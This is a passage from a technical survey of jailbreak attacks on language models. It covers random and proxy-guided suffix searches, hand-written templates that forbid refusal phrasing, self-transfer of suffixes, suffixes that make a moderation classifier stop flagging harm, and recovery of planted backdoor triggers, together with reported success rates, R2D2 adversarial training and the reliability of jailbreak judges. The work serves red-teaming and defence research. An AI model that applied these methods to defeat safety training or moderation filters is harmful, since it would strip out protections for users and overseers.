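Longer suffixes can help when the target is longer. Hayase and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct reproduce exact strings. With a 20-token prompt and a budget of $1 per target, they failed on 39 targets of more than 20 tokens. With a 40-token prompt and a budget of $2, they succeeded on all 39, at a mean cost of $0.41 per target. A prompt probably needs more tokens to determine 30 output tokens than to produce only "Sure".

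Hayase and colleagues saw a similar benefit from longer suffixes when they attacked OpenAI's content-moderation model, which scores text for each type of harm. They searched for one suffix that would stop the model from flagging harmful strings in general. A 20-token suffix worked on 99.2% of unseen strings after 2,000 API requests, while a 5-token suffix worked on 94.8% after 40,000. Very short suffixes may offer too few useful token combinations.

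### PAL and RAL

An attacker without the target model's weights can use another model's gradients to choose which changes to try. PAL, short for proxy-guided attack on language models, does this with an open model called the proxy. At each step, it:

1. computes gradients on the proxy and samples 128 candidate suffixes, as in GCG;
2. scores all 128 on the proxy and keeps the best 32;
3. queries the target model with those 32 and continues with the best one.

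The attack therefore tests only a quarter of the candidates on the target model. Sitawarin and colleagues used Vicuna-7B as the proxy and started from a suffix already optimised on it. In some runs, they also fine-tuned the proxy on the target's answers to make the two models behave more alike.

RAL, the random-search version, drops the proxy and tries 32 random candidates per step. Unlike the search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, it uses no hand-written template, targets a whole sentence, and starts from a suffix of 20 exclamation marks.

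Sitawarin and colleagues also used 50 AdvBench requests and allowed 25,000 queries for each. Two of them judged the answers by hand and counted a success only if the answer gave clearly harmful help. The costs in the table are estimates of the average spending up to the first success. The costs for Llama 2 are calculated as if the attacker reached it through OpenAI's API.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) |
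|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | 26%, $0.60 | – | – |
| PAL, fixed proxy | 48%, $1.54 | 78%, $0.24 | 70%, $0.53 |
| PAL, fine-tuned proxy | 42%, $1.93 | 84%, $0.40 | 74%, $0.88 |

The proxy nearly doubled the success rate on Llama 2, but each success cost more than twice as much. Fine-tuning the proxy helped slightly on GPT-3.5 but not on Llama 2. With only 50 requests, a difference of six percentage points is three requests.

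It is unclear why the proxy helped, because without fine-tuning its loss tended to stay flat or rise as the target's loss fell. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the two losses still agree for typical suffixes and diverge only for the best ones. In that case, the proxy could screen out bad candidates but could not identify the best.

RAL reached 26%, while Andriushchenko and colleagues later reached 100% on the same Llama 2 model with the same basic kind of search. They used GPT-4 as the judge instead of human readers, which may have inflated their figure. But much of the gap must come from what they added to the search, especially the template and the starting suffix.

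### Hayase and colleagues' query-based attack

Hayase and colleagues' Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ) attack also uses a proxy but computes no gradients, even on the proxy. It changes single tokens at random to produce 8,192 candidates, scores them on the proxy and sends the best 32 to the target.

GCQ also keeps the best 128 suffixes in a buffer. At each step, it tries changes to the best one, and any result that beats the worst suffix in the buffer takes that suffix's place. This gives GCQ other suffixes to return to, unlike the simple search, which keeps only its current best. The buffer also cut costs by about 30%, because the attack can stop adding up the logprobs of a target string's tokens once a candidate is already worse than everything in the buffer.

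The buffer also makes the attack less sensitive to noise in the API's logprobs. Hayase and colleagues scored one prompt 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst suffixes in the buffer usually differed by at least 3, so they did not correct for the noise. Even so, only about 90% of the successful prompts produced their target string again on a second try.

The proxy doesn't have to share the target's weaknesses. To attack GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Hayase and colleagues used the base version of Mistral 7B, which has no safety training to break and is therefore a poor source for ordinary transfer attacks. In their tests on open models, suffixes optimised only on Vicuna-13B never made Vicuna-7B reproduce a target string, but GCQ succeeded on 38.8% of the strings when it used Vicuna-13B as a proxy and also queried Vicuna-7B.

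The starting prompt mattered most. Hayase and colleagues began with the target string repeated as many times as would fit, which solved 28% of the targets before any search. When they started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 targets within the budget. They note that the starting point barely affects the success rate in image attacks, by contrast.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) used an evolutionary search, a close relative of random search, against Jev, a commercial model that generates no text. Jev answers a developer's question by returning a probability for each permitted option. The attack keeps 16 suffixes, makes 64 variants per round by inserting, deleting or swapping words, and selects those that raise the probability of the wrong answer. A search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes, and the attack flipped 58 of 180 confident, correct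 decisions. Common hand-written tricks flipped none in 10,240 tests. Random search therefore remains practical in late 2026 against systems that have to report probabilities to be useful.

### The trojan competition

Shrinking the vocabulary also makes the search easier. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine-learning security. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition. The organisers trained five versions of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret trigger, different for each model. They did this by adding the trigger to 25% of the training prompts and marking the harmful answers to those prompts as the better ones. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate reward model gave lower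 scores to more harmful answers, and the final score was the sum over the five models.

Plain random search was very inefficient because each position had about 32,000 possible tokens. The winning team noticed that all five models came from the same base model. Each model's trigger tokens had appeared unusually often in its training data, so their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) should have moved further than those of other tokens. For each model, the team kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed strongly from their embeddings in all four other models.

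This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. The team also restricted the search to five-token strings. Fifty candidates give about 300 million such strings, compared with more than 10^22 for the full vocabulary.

The winning entry scored −33.41, compared with −37.73 for the true triggers and +12.05 without any trigger. For two of the models, however, the team used gradients to narrow the vocabulary instead. Andriushchenko and colleagues separately report −30.22 for random search with the restricted vocabulary, compared with −37.48 for the true triggers. On these figures, random search alone covered about 85% of the distance between the score without a trigger and the score with the true triggers, and the winning entry covered about 91%.

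On one model, the gradient-guided search found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger, although the two shared no tokens, so the search found another weakness in the model instead of recovering the planted one.

The same simple search became effective once the team had removed most of the tokens, which suggests that vocabulary size was a major obstacle. But the competition doesn't show that random search could find such triggers in ordinary use, because someone checking a suspicious model rarely has four others trained from the same base with different triggers.

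### What gradients add and cost

Gradients have a similar purpose in GCG, where they narrow the tokens to try at each position from the whole vocabulary to 256. *Claudini* counts 2N operations per token for a forward pass of a model with N parameters, and 4N for a backward pass. Computing the gradient takes one of each, which equals three forward passes. A GCG step with 512 candidates uses another 512 forward passes to evaluate them, so the gradient accounts for only about 0.6% of the computation.

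The greater drawback of using gradients is that the attacker needs the model's weights and enough memory for the backward pass. Gradients also make it harder to attack several models at once. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) points out that gradient-based attacks on a group of models usually need them all to share a tokenizer. The paper's attack, RAILS, is a random local search that uses only the models' outputs, so it can optimise one prompt against models with different vocabularies.

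The shortlist is also unreliable, for a geometric reason given in *TAO-Attack* (2026). Replacing a token moves its embedding to a new point. GCG estimates the benefit by multiplying the length of that move by the cosine of its angle to the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A long move in a poor direction can therefore outrank a short move in a good one. Suppose token A is 10 units away at an angle of 80° to the best direction, and token B is 1.5 units away at 20°. GCG ranks A higher, because 10 × cos 80° = 1.74 and 1.5 × cos 20° = 1.41, even though most of A's move is perpendicular to the best direction and the gradient is least reliable for long moves. TAO-Attack considers direction separately.

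Several experiments have removed the gradients from a GCG-style attack and sampled tokens at random instead. Sitawarin and colleagues did so with GCG++, their improved version of GCG, and measured how often Llama-2-7B produced the exact target opening. After 1,000 steps, the rate was 94% with gradients and 78% without, compared with 56% for the original GCG. The random version beat GCG because it kept the other improvements, the largest of which was a formatting fix. Llama 2 is much more likely to begin its answer with a space token than without one. Allowing for this in the target alone raised GCG's success rate from 56% to 76%, a larger gain than the 16 percentage points that gradients added to GCG++.

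Hayase and colleagues reached a similar result by changing how GCG uses its queries. Their version tries one random replacement at each position, finds the position where a replacement helps most, and tries more tokens there, whereas GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. With gradients, this version needed about half as many queries as GCG on Vicuna-7B, and without them it still outperformed the original GCG by about 30%.

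The third comparison comes from prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), choosing tokens at random worked about as well on a Qwen model as choosing them with GCG's gradients, and sometimes better.

These results suggest that gradients help moderately at best. But most of them used targets that the model could plausibly produce, such as an affirmative opening. Claudini used much harder targets and found a much larger gap.

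### How random search ranks in Claudini

*Claudini* compares 33 existing methods on the same task, finding a 15-token suffix that makes a model output 10 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The tests covered five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each attack could use 10^17 operations, which allows very roughly 300,000 forward passes on a model with seven billion parameters. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed at most 10,000 queries per random-search run, so a shortage of queries is unlikely to explain a poor result for random search in *Claudini*.

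The table gives a selection of the results, with losses averaged over the five models. A lower loss is better.

| Rank of 33 | Method | Gradients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-GCG-LSGM, a descendant of GCG | Yes | 3.23 |
| 2 | TAO, the token ranking from TAO-Attack | Yes | 3.26 |
| 8 | GCG | Yes | 4.43 |
| 22 | LLS, a genetic algorithm | No | 10.51 |
| 27 | Random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | No | 12.33 |
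| 28 | RAILS | No | 13.01 |
| 30 | BoN, adapted to keep random edits that help | No | 15.73 |
| 33 | COLD-Attack | Yes | 17.77 |

All the leading methods used gradients, and the best gradient-free method had more than twice GCG's loss. But three gradient-based methods ranked below random search, including COLD-Attack, which came last.

The size of the losses suggests that they are averages per target token. If so, random search made little progress on Llama-2-7B, where its loss was 9.82. Giving each of the model's 32,000 tokens equal probability would produce a loss of 10.37. GCG's loss of 4.15 corresponds to a probability of about 1.6% per target token.

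This is a poor result for random search as a general optimiser, but not for the jailbreak. Claudini removed the template, the prepared starting suffixes and the judge, and replaced the first-token target with the full 10-token sequence. According to its appendix, a low rank doesn't make a method weak, because the method may depend on features that the test excludes. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed their search to raise the probability of one plausible word after a prompt that already encourages it, which many random changes may do. A random change is much less likely to help with ten unrelated tokens, so a shortlist of promising tokens is more useful there.

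The comparison also used the original settings for random search. Claudini tuned the 25 best-ranked methods further, which lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, but random search ranked too low to be included. Similar tuning might have narrowed its gap to GCG, though probably not by much.

The gap has since grown for attackers who have the weights. In Claudini's main experiment, AI agents wrote, tested and improved new attack algorithms without human help. The best algorithms by Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average loss of 1.85, mostly by combining and tuning earlier gradient-based methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima, such as randomly replacing some tokens when a search stopped improving. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for harmful content, an agent-written attack succeeded on 80% of unseen harmful requests, compared with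 47.5% for the best existing method.

None of these algorithms works directly on a model that exposes only logprobs, which leaves random search and its variants, with or without a proxy. Anyone testing an open-weight model in 2026 should also use gradient-based attacks, since a model that withstands random search may still be vulnerable to them.

One agent, GPT-5.5, avoided most of the optimisation by putting the target itself into the starting suffix, which was long enough to hold it. Hayase and colleagues had done much the same. On Qwen-2.5-7B this gave a test loss of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the best algorithm that did not use the trick. The researchers left it out of the main comparison because they wanted better search algorithms. In a later prompt-injection test, where the target was a single fixed word, the same version did worse than the tuned existing methods, so a starting suffix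 that works well for one task may not suit another.

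## The prompt template and the starting suffix

A search that keeps only improvements depends heavily on where it begins. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, a hand-written template and an initial suffix determine the starting point. The template stays the same for every request to a given model, while the search changes the suffix.

### What the template contributes

The template prescribes the form of the answer, which must begin with a compliant sentence that restates the request, and prohibits the wording of refusals.

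The instruction about wording only has to cover a few phrases, because refusals tend to open with the same ones. The model can still refuse, because the template creates a conflict between its safety training, which taught it to refuse harmful requests, and other training, which taught it to follow instructions. Llama 2 refuses every time when the attacker uses only the template.

A template that never succeeds alone can still make the search much easier. Suppose a user asks for the name of a fruit and the attacker wants the answer to start with "Banana". Without a template, the model gives "Banana" a probability of one in a million, a logprob of −13.8. With a template, the probability is 1%, a logprob of −4.6. Under greedy decoding the model outputs something else in both cases, so the measured success rate is 0% for both. But to reach a probability of 50%, the search has to raise the logprob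 by 13.1 without the template and only 3.9 with it. If each change the search keeps adds 0.2 on average, it needs about 66 successful changes without the template and 20 with it.

The template also affects the text after the first word, which the search doesn't optimise. Without a template, an attacker has to guide that text through the optimisation target, which takes more iterations. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 AdvBench requests and found that a suffix could produce the usual affirmative opening but the model would then refuse anyway. When they lengthened the target sentence so that the model also had to describe its own answer as harmful, GCG's success rate rose from 54% to 82%, but the average number of iterations rose from 510 to 955. A template gives its guidance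 in ordinary words, so the search can keep a one-token target.

### Self-transfer

Self-transfer supplies the starting suffix. The attacker first runs the search on a request that is fairly easy to jailbreak. The suffix that works becomes the initial suffix for harder requests, and the search adapts it to each one. Self-transfer uses only one model, so it is not a transfer attack in the usual sense and is little evidence of whether a suffix would work on a different model.

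Starting from a suffix that already scores well makes the search less likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum.

A suffix found for one request can be a useful starting point for another, because the two searches share the model, the target token and most of the prompt, including the template. Only the request differs. In the fruit example, suppose the search has found a suffix that makes "Banana" likely, and the user now asks what to put in a lunchbox. The old suffix might give "Banana" a probability of 15%, compared with 0.1% for a string of arbitrary words, so a few more changes could be enough.

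*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) offers an explanation, based on the model's internals, for why one suffix can work with many requests. Language models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, including the chat-template tokens just before the answer. The study found that GCG suffixes suppress the representation of the user's instruction in those last tokens, so swapping in another request should change the outcome less. It also found that starting from an existing or hand-written jailbreak suffix gives an optimiser a strong head start in producing this effect.

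Jia and colleagues developed the same idea independently for GCG and call it easy-to-hard initialisation. They first ran GCG on one request with four starting suffixes, each made from a single repeated punctuation mark or symbol. The loss fell at different speeds, and they saw no good way to pick the best start in advance. A suffix that had worked on another request brought the loss down faster than any of those four. They also found that requests about fraud were among the easiest to optimise for on Llama 2, so they took their first suffix from that category.

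The next table shows how each of their changes affected GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The "several tokens at once" version combines the best single-token substitutions from each step into one larger change.

| Change to GCG | Success rate | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
| Longer target sentence | 82% | 955 |
| Several tokens at once | 72% | 418 |
| Suffix from an easier request | 68% | 64 |
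| All three changes | 100% | 55 |

The borrowed suffix cut the number of iterations to an eighth, while the success rate rose by 14 percentage points, or seven requests. So for GCG it mainly saved time. The true saving is smaller, because finding the first suffix also takes work, which the 64 iterations don't appear to include. Jia and colleagues also describe making the first suffix with all their improvements. If they did so in this comparison too, the result for the borrowed suffix may partly reflect the longer target.

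### What each part adds

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured their attack as they added its parts one at a time. The rates below are for the same 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Template only | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
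| GPT-4o, default template | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |

For Llama-2-7B with template and search, the paper's text gives 48% instead of 50%, a difference of one request.

The template alone failed on both Llama models. Adding search succeeded on every request to Llama-3-8B, but on only half of those to the older Llama-2-7B. Self-transfer then succeeded on the other half, so working suffixes existed for those requests and the plain search had missed them. The 50% success rate therefore reflects the weakness of the search at least as much as the strength of the model, and an evaluator who had stopped there would have called Llama 2 fairly robust. On Llama-3-8B, self-transfer could only save time, since search already succeeded on every request.

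Gemma-7B lies in between. The template succeeded on 10 requests, search added 32 and self-transfer added the last 8.

The parts always come in the same order, so the table can't show how well the search would do without the template. The nearest comparison is RAL, which used no template and succeeded about half as often on Llama 2 as search with the template. RAL differed in other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the template.

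The order also makes it misleading to read the 0% on the Llama models as the template's contribution, because the template and the search can both be necessary. If the template raises a token's probability from one in a million to 1%, that gain doesn't appear in the first column, and the search gets all the credit for a success even though it made only the last step.

### R2D2

The clearest evidence of how much the template matters comes from a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained specifically to resist GCG. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to withstand the attacks. GCG is slow for this purpose because it needed about 20 minutes on an A100 to produce one attack on a model of this size, and training requires thousands of attacks.

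Mazeika and colleagues avoided starting each attack afresh. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeated these steps 500 times:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve them with five steps of GCG against the current version of the model.
2. Update the model so that it resists the improved prompts.
3. Return the prompts to the pool, where later rounds can improve them further.

The researchers reset a fifth of the pool after every 50 updates to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

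For an attack prompt x with a compliant target string t, the model was trained to minimise the sum of three losses. The first two are

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x)) and L_toward = −log p(r | x),

where r is a fixed refusal. The first loss grows when the compliant string becomes likely, and the second shrinks when the refusal does. The third loss is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

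Adversarial training worked well against GCG, which succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried their standard template on the model, with random search and self-transfer. This combination had succeeded on every request to Llama 2, but it succeeded on 12% (6 of 50) with this model. They then replaced the template with one built around an example request and answer. The new template alone succeeded on 90% of requests, and adding random search with "Step" as the target raised that to 100%.

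The standard attack probably did badly because its search raises the probability of an affirmative opening. GCG had done the same throughout R2D2 training, and the away loss had taught the model to avoid such openings. The second template prompts the model to continue a pattern, with answers that need not begin with "Sure", and R2D2 training had not covered that kind of attack.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found other signs that the model had learned something narrower than refusing harmful requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in the training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model seems to have learned to refuse that phrasing. It answered 17 of 40 harmless requests phrased the same way. With the chat template in place, it also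 refused 308 of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the comparable model without R2D2 refused none. Standard benchmarks usually leave out the chat template, so they had not revealed these refusals.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried an attack that puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the harmful question. It succeeded on 42.5% of 40 requests to the R2D2 model, while GCG succeeded on none. This supports the view that the model's defence did not cover attacks that use examples. The defence still helped somewhat, since the same attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests to the comparable model without it.

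The shortcut about phrasing explains less of the harmful behaviour than one might expect. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded the harmful requests politely, R2D2 complied with 12.5% of them and the comparable model with 52.5%. The true rates are probably higher because their automatic judge missed several harmful answers, but polite wording alone didn't undo the training.

### Adapting the attack to each model

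This attack is "adaptive" only in a limited sense. For each new model, a person studies how it responds, writes or chooses a template, and picks a target token that fits it. After that, only the suffix changes from request to request, and the search adjusts it automatically.

An attacker therefore does the handwork once and can reuse the template for any number of requests. The template was tuned while looking at 50 requests, but the attack also works on others. Chao and colleagues tested it on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, most of which do not come from AdvBench, and it succeeded on 90% of them for Llama-2-7B with a different judge, so the template is fitted mostly to the model rather than to the original 50 requests.

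Skipping this step can make a model look robust. Xhonneux and colleagues developed two forms of adversarial training, CAT and CAPO, that need less computation because they perturb the token embeddings directly instead of searching for actual tokens. They ran the attack from Andriushchenko and colleagues using the commands published with its code. It succeeded on every request to the original Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and on none of the requests to the versions trained with CAT and CAPO.

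Those zeros resemble the 12% on R2D2, which also came from a template designed for other models. Other results in the same study give reason to doubt that the models are as robust as the zeros suggest. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to the CAT version of Phi-3-Mini, the same rate as before the training. PAIR failed completely on the CAPO version, but the attack with 64 examples succeeded on 17.5%, so a template built around examples is the obvious next one to try on that model. Until someone tries it, 0% means only that the standard template failed. An attack fitted to the model could have a much higher success rate, but the rate could also stay at zero, since the training made both versions far more resistant to GCG.

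*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that existing attack ideas are enough to expose weaknesses in defences if testers apply them adaptively and carefully. One of its attacks is a genetic search in which a language model suggests the changes, so the search can rewrite whole sentences instead of swapping random tokens. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attack prompts. Either could do some of the work that Andriushchenko and colleagues did by hand when they wrote a new template.

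Defenders can automate their side in the same way. *CHASE* (2026) trains a model against an attacker that learns to reword requests by reinforcement learning, with no templates to copy. It reports that this makes the model robust to a broader range of other attacks than training on fixed attack templates does. The paper contrasts this with R2D2, which it describes as both trained and evaluated on GCG. R2D2's training did use only GCG, but the description is a little unfair because Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 on many attacks and reported where it was weaker.

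### Whether the template does most of the work

A sceptic could say that the attack is really a hand-written jailbreak with some optimisation attached. Whether that is true depends on the model.

The template accounted for most of the successes on R2D2 and GPT-4o. The example-based template accounted for 45 of the 50 on R2D2, and the custom template for 36 of the 50 on GPT-4o. In both cases, the decisive step was a person's choice of a new template after the standard one had failed. On R2D2, even search and self-transfer together could not make up for the wrong template. The template's role is clearer still for the Claude models, since the attack on them used no random search.

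The template and the prepared suffix must also account for nearly all of the attack's success on weakly protected models. In JailbreakBench, the attack needed an average of two queries per request on Vicuna-13B and three on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is too few for the search to have contributed much.

The objection is wrong for the Llama models, where the template alone never succeeded. It is also mostly wrong for Gemma-7B and GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-4 Turbo, 34 of the 48 successes came only after the attackers added search and self-transfer, although the published figures don't separate the effects of the two.

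For Llama 2, though, most of the searching happens before the attacker turns to a given request. Chao and colleagues report an average of 25 queries per request, compared with 256,000 for GCG, but note that the 25 exclude the queries used to develop the template and find the starting suffix. If that preparation took 50,000 queries, spreading them over 100 requests would add 500 to each. The total would be about 21 times the reported average, but still only about 0.2% of GCG's. Random search does find the suffix that makes the attack work on Llama 2, but a suffix found for one request serves as the starting point for the others, which then need much less searching.

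A hand-written template also needs to be fitted to the target model. Chao and colleagues also tested the most popular template from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected such prompts. It succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna-13B and on none to Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI had blocked this template because it was well known. A developer can block any fixed text once it is public, but a search can produce a new suffix each time.

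## Success rates, judges and defences

In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on almost every model they attacked, including three sizes of Llama 2, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, at 96%. These rates come from a collection of attacks fitted to each model, so they don't measure the success of random search alone. The template was enough for several models, and the researchers never ran a random search on the Claude models themselves.

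### The design behind the 2024 figure

The researchers sent GPT-4 each answer with the request it was meant to fulfil. GPT-4 rated the answer from 1 to 10, taking clarity, detail and accuracy into account, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. Refusals and irrelevant answers were supposed to get a 1.

A request counted as a success if any restart or sampled answer scored a 10, and repeated attempts can raise the success rate a great deal. The best earlier attack on Llama-2-7B, which used persuasive rewordings, succeeded on 92% of requests with ten attempts and on 46% with one. Random search with self-transfer reached 100% on that model in a single run.

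Fifty requests is also a small sample. An attack that works on 94% of such requests would succeed on all 50 about 4.5% of the time, so a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate in the mid-90s percent.

GPT-4 both decided when to stop the search and graded the result, so a single mistake by GPT-4 could end the search and count as a success. Andriushchenko and colleagues recognised the risk of overfitting to their judge and regraded the answers with three others: Llama-3-70B with the grading instructions from JailbreakBench, a rule that looks for typical refusal phrases, and Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to classify unsafe content.

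| Model (2024 tests) | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Llama-2-70B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemma-7B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 100% | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| Average of all ten models compared | 100% | 100% | 96% | 92% |

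The choice of judge changes the measured success rate by up to 14 percentage points, or seven requests. Even if the lowest figure, 86%, is correct, the attack works on most requests.

The phrase-matching rule gives weaker support than its 96% average suggests, because the standard template includes an instruction not to use the phrases the rule checks for. A model can follow that instruction and still write nothing harmful. The template built around an example has no such instruction. Combined with random search and self-transfer, it succeeded on 76% of requests to Llama-2-7B according to GPT-4, but on 16% according to the rule. Harmful answers that included a disclaimer could explain some of that gap, since the rule would count them as failures.

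Claude 2.1 shows the opposite error. With prefilling and a single try, the rule counted 68% of its answers as jailbreaks and GPT-4 counted 14%. The rule counts this model's empty lists of steps as jailbreaks because they contain no refusal, and GPT-4 may have counted some because they were laid out like full answers. Under the JailbreakBench instructions, an answer that starts with "Sure" but lacks the harmful content must count as safe. But the comparison of four judges included no Claude model, so it doesn't show whether a judge following those instructions would have marked the empty answers as safe.

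### Judges compared with people

Boreiko and colleagues measured how often judges make mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which attack or model had produced each one. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request.

A judge can wrongly accept a failed attack or miss a successful one. If a is the true success rate, f the share of failed attacks that the judge accepts and m the share of successful attacks that it misses, the reported rate is

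r = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

The last column of the table applies this formula to an attack that truly succeeds half the time.

| Judge | Failed attacks accepted (f) | Successful attacks missed (m) | Reported rate if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, the researchers' own instructions | 10% | 6% | 52.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 10% | 13% | 48.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4% | 18% | 43.0% |
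| Llama-3-70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 3% | 42% | 30.5% |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 8% | 52% | 28.0% |

The same attack could therefore have a reported success rate of 28% or 52%. Two of the rows use the same model with different instructions. Boreiko and colleagues think the JailbreakBench version misses so much because the judge often fails to recognise which categories count as harmful. Their own instructions list these categories.

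These error rates don't apply directly to other experiments. Llama-3-70B with the JailbreakBench instructions missed 42% of the successful attacks here, but it had classified all 500 answers as jailbreaks in the comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The template used there asks for an explicit, step-by-step answer, which is probably easier to recognise as a jailbreak. Since a strict judge accepted all 500, there is fairly good evidence that most of the 2024 successes were real.

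*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found even larger differences when it tested judges on 596 answers with human labels. A dedicated classifier found 97.4% of the real jailbreaks, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were not jailbreaks. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the real ones.

A judge's wrong acceptances can also change which attack looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are real jailbreaks. Suppose attack A has a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 50%, while attack B has 60% and 90%. The corrected rates are 45% and 54%, so B is better. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. This attack samples many randomly altered prompts and counts a success if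 the judge accepts any answer.

### Whether the answers are useful

A judge may correctly decide that a model complied even though the answer would help nobody. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded on 43% of requests to GPT-4. They found the full answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own grading method, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is, then computes

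score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, while the scores for how specific and how convincing the response is range from 0 to 1. An empty list of steps isn't a refusal, but it scores about 0, the same as a refusal, because it is neither specific nor convincing.

Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Matching refusal phrases overrated answers by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01. The grading instructions published with PAIR, from which Andriushchenko and colleagues took theirs, overrated answers by 0.15. But that figure is for the average score, and requiring a 10 out of 10 is stricter, so the 2024 success rates may not be inflated by the same amount.

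The study also tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. They also applied them to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers.

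Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before.

The second accuracy counts only questions on which the jailbreak got an answer, so the tax does not penalise an attack for failing.

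Llama-3.1-70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, but jailbreaking it with PAIR cut that accuracy by about 91%, to roughly 8%. Two other jailbreaks, putting many example answers in the prompt and fine-tuning the refusals away, barely reduced accuracy, so the model still had the ability and some jailbreaks interfered with it. Rewording mathematics problems to mention dangerous objects made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR succeeded on more than 99% of the reworded problems, but the attacks tested reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

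Nikolić and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, for eight attacks, but not for random search. The tax was highest for methods that substantially rewrite the request, whereas random search keeps its wording. GCG, which also adds a suffix, succeeded about as often as one of these rewriting attacks on the school maths problems but had a much lower tax. Random search may therefore have a fairly low tax, although its template asks for short steps, which limits the detail. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that an answer rated 10 isn't always useful, and suggest that an attacker could ask follow-up questions.

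### Random search on ten open models

The most thorough test of the attack on open models is the 2025 comparison by Boreiko and colleagues. They used the HarmBench classifier to grade the answers to 300 HarmBench requests. They ran all ten models at temperature zero, so that the attack could not succeed just because a model occasionally sampled a harmful answer.

| Model (2025 tests) | GCG | Random search | Random search adapted to a filter |
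|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 82% | 63% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28% | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% | 95% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 97% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1% | 95% | 81% |
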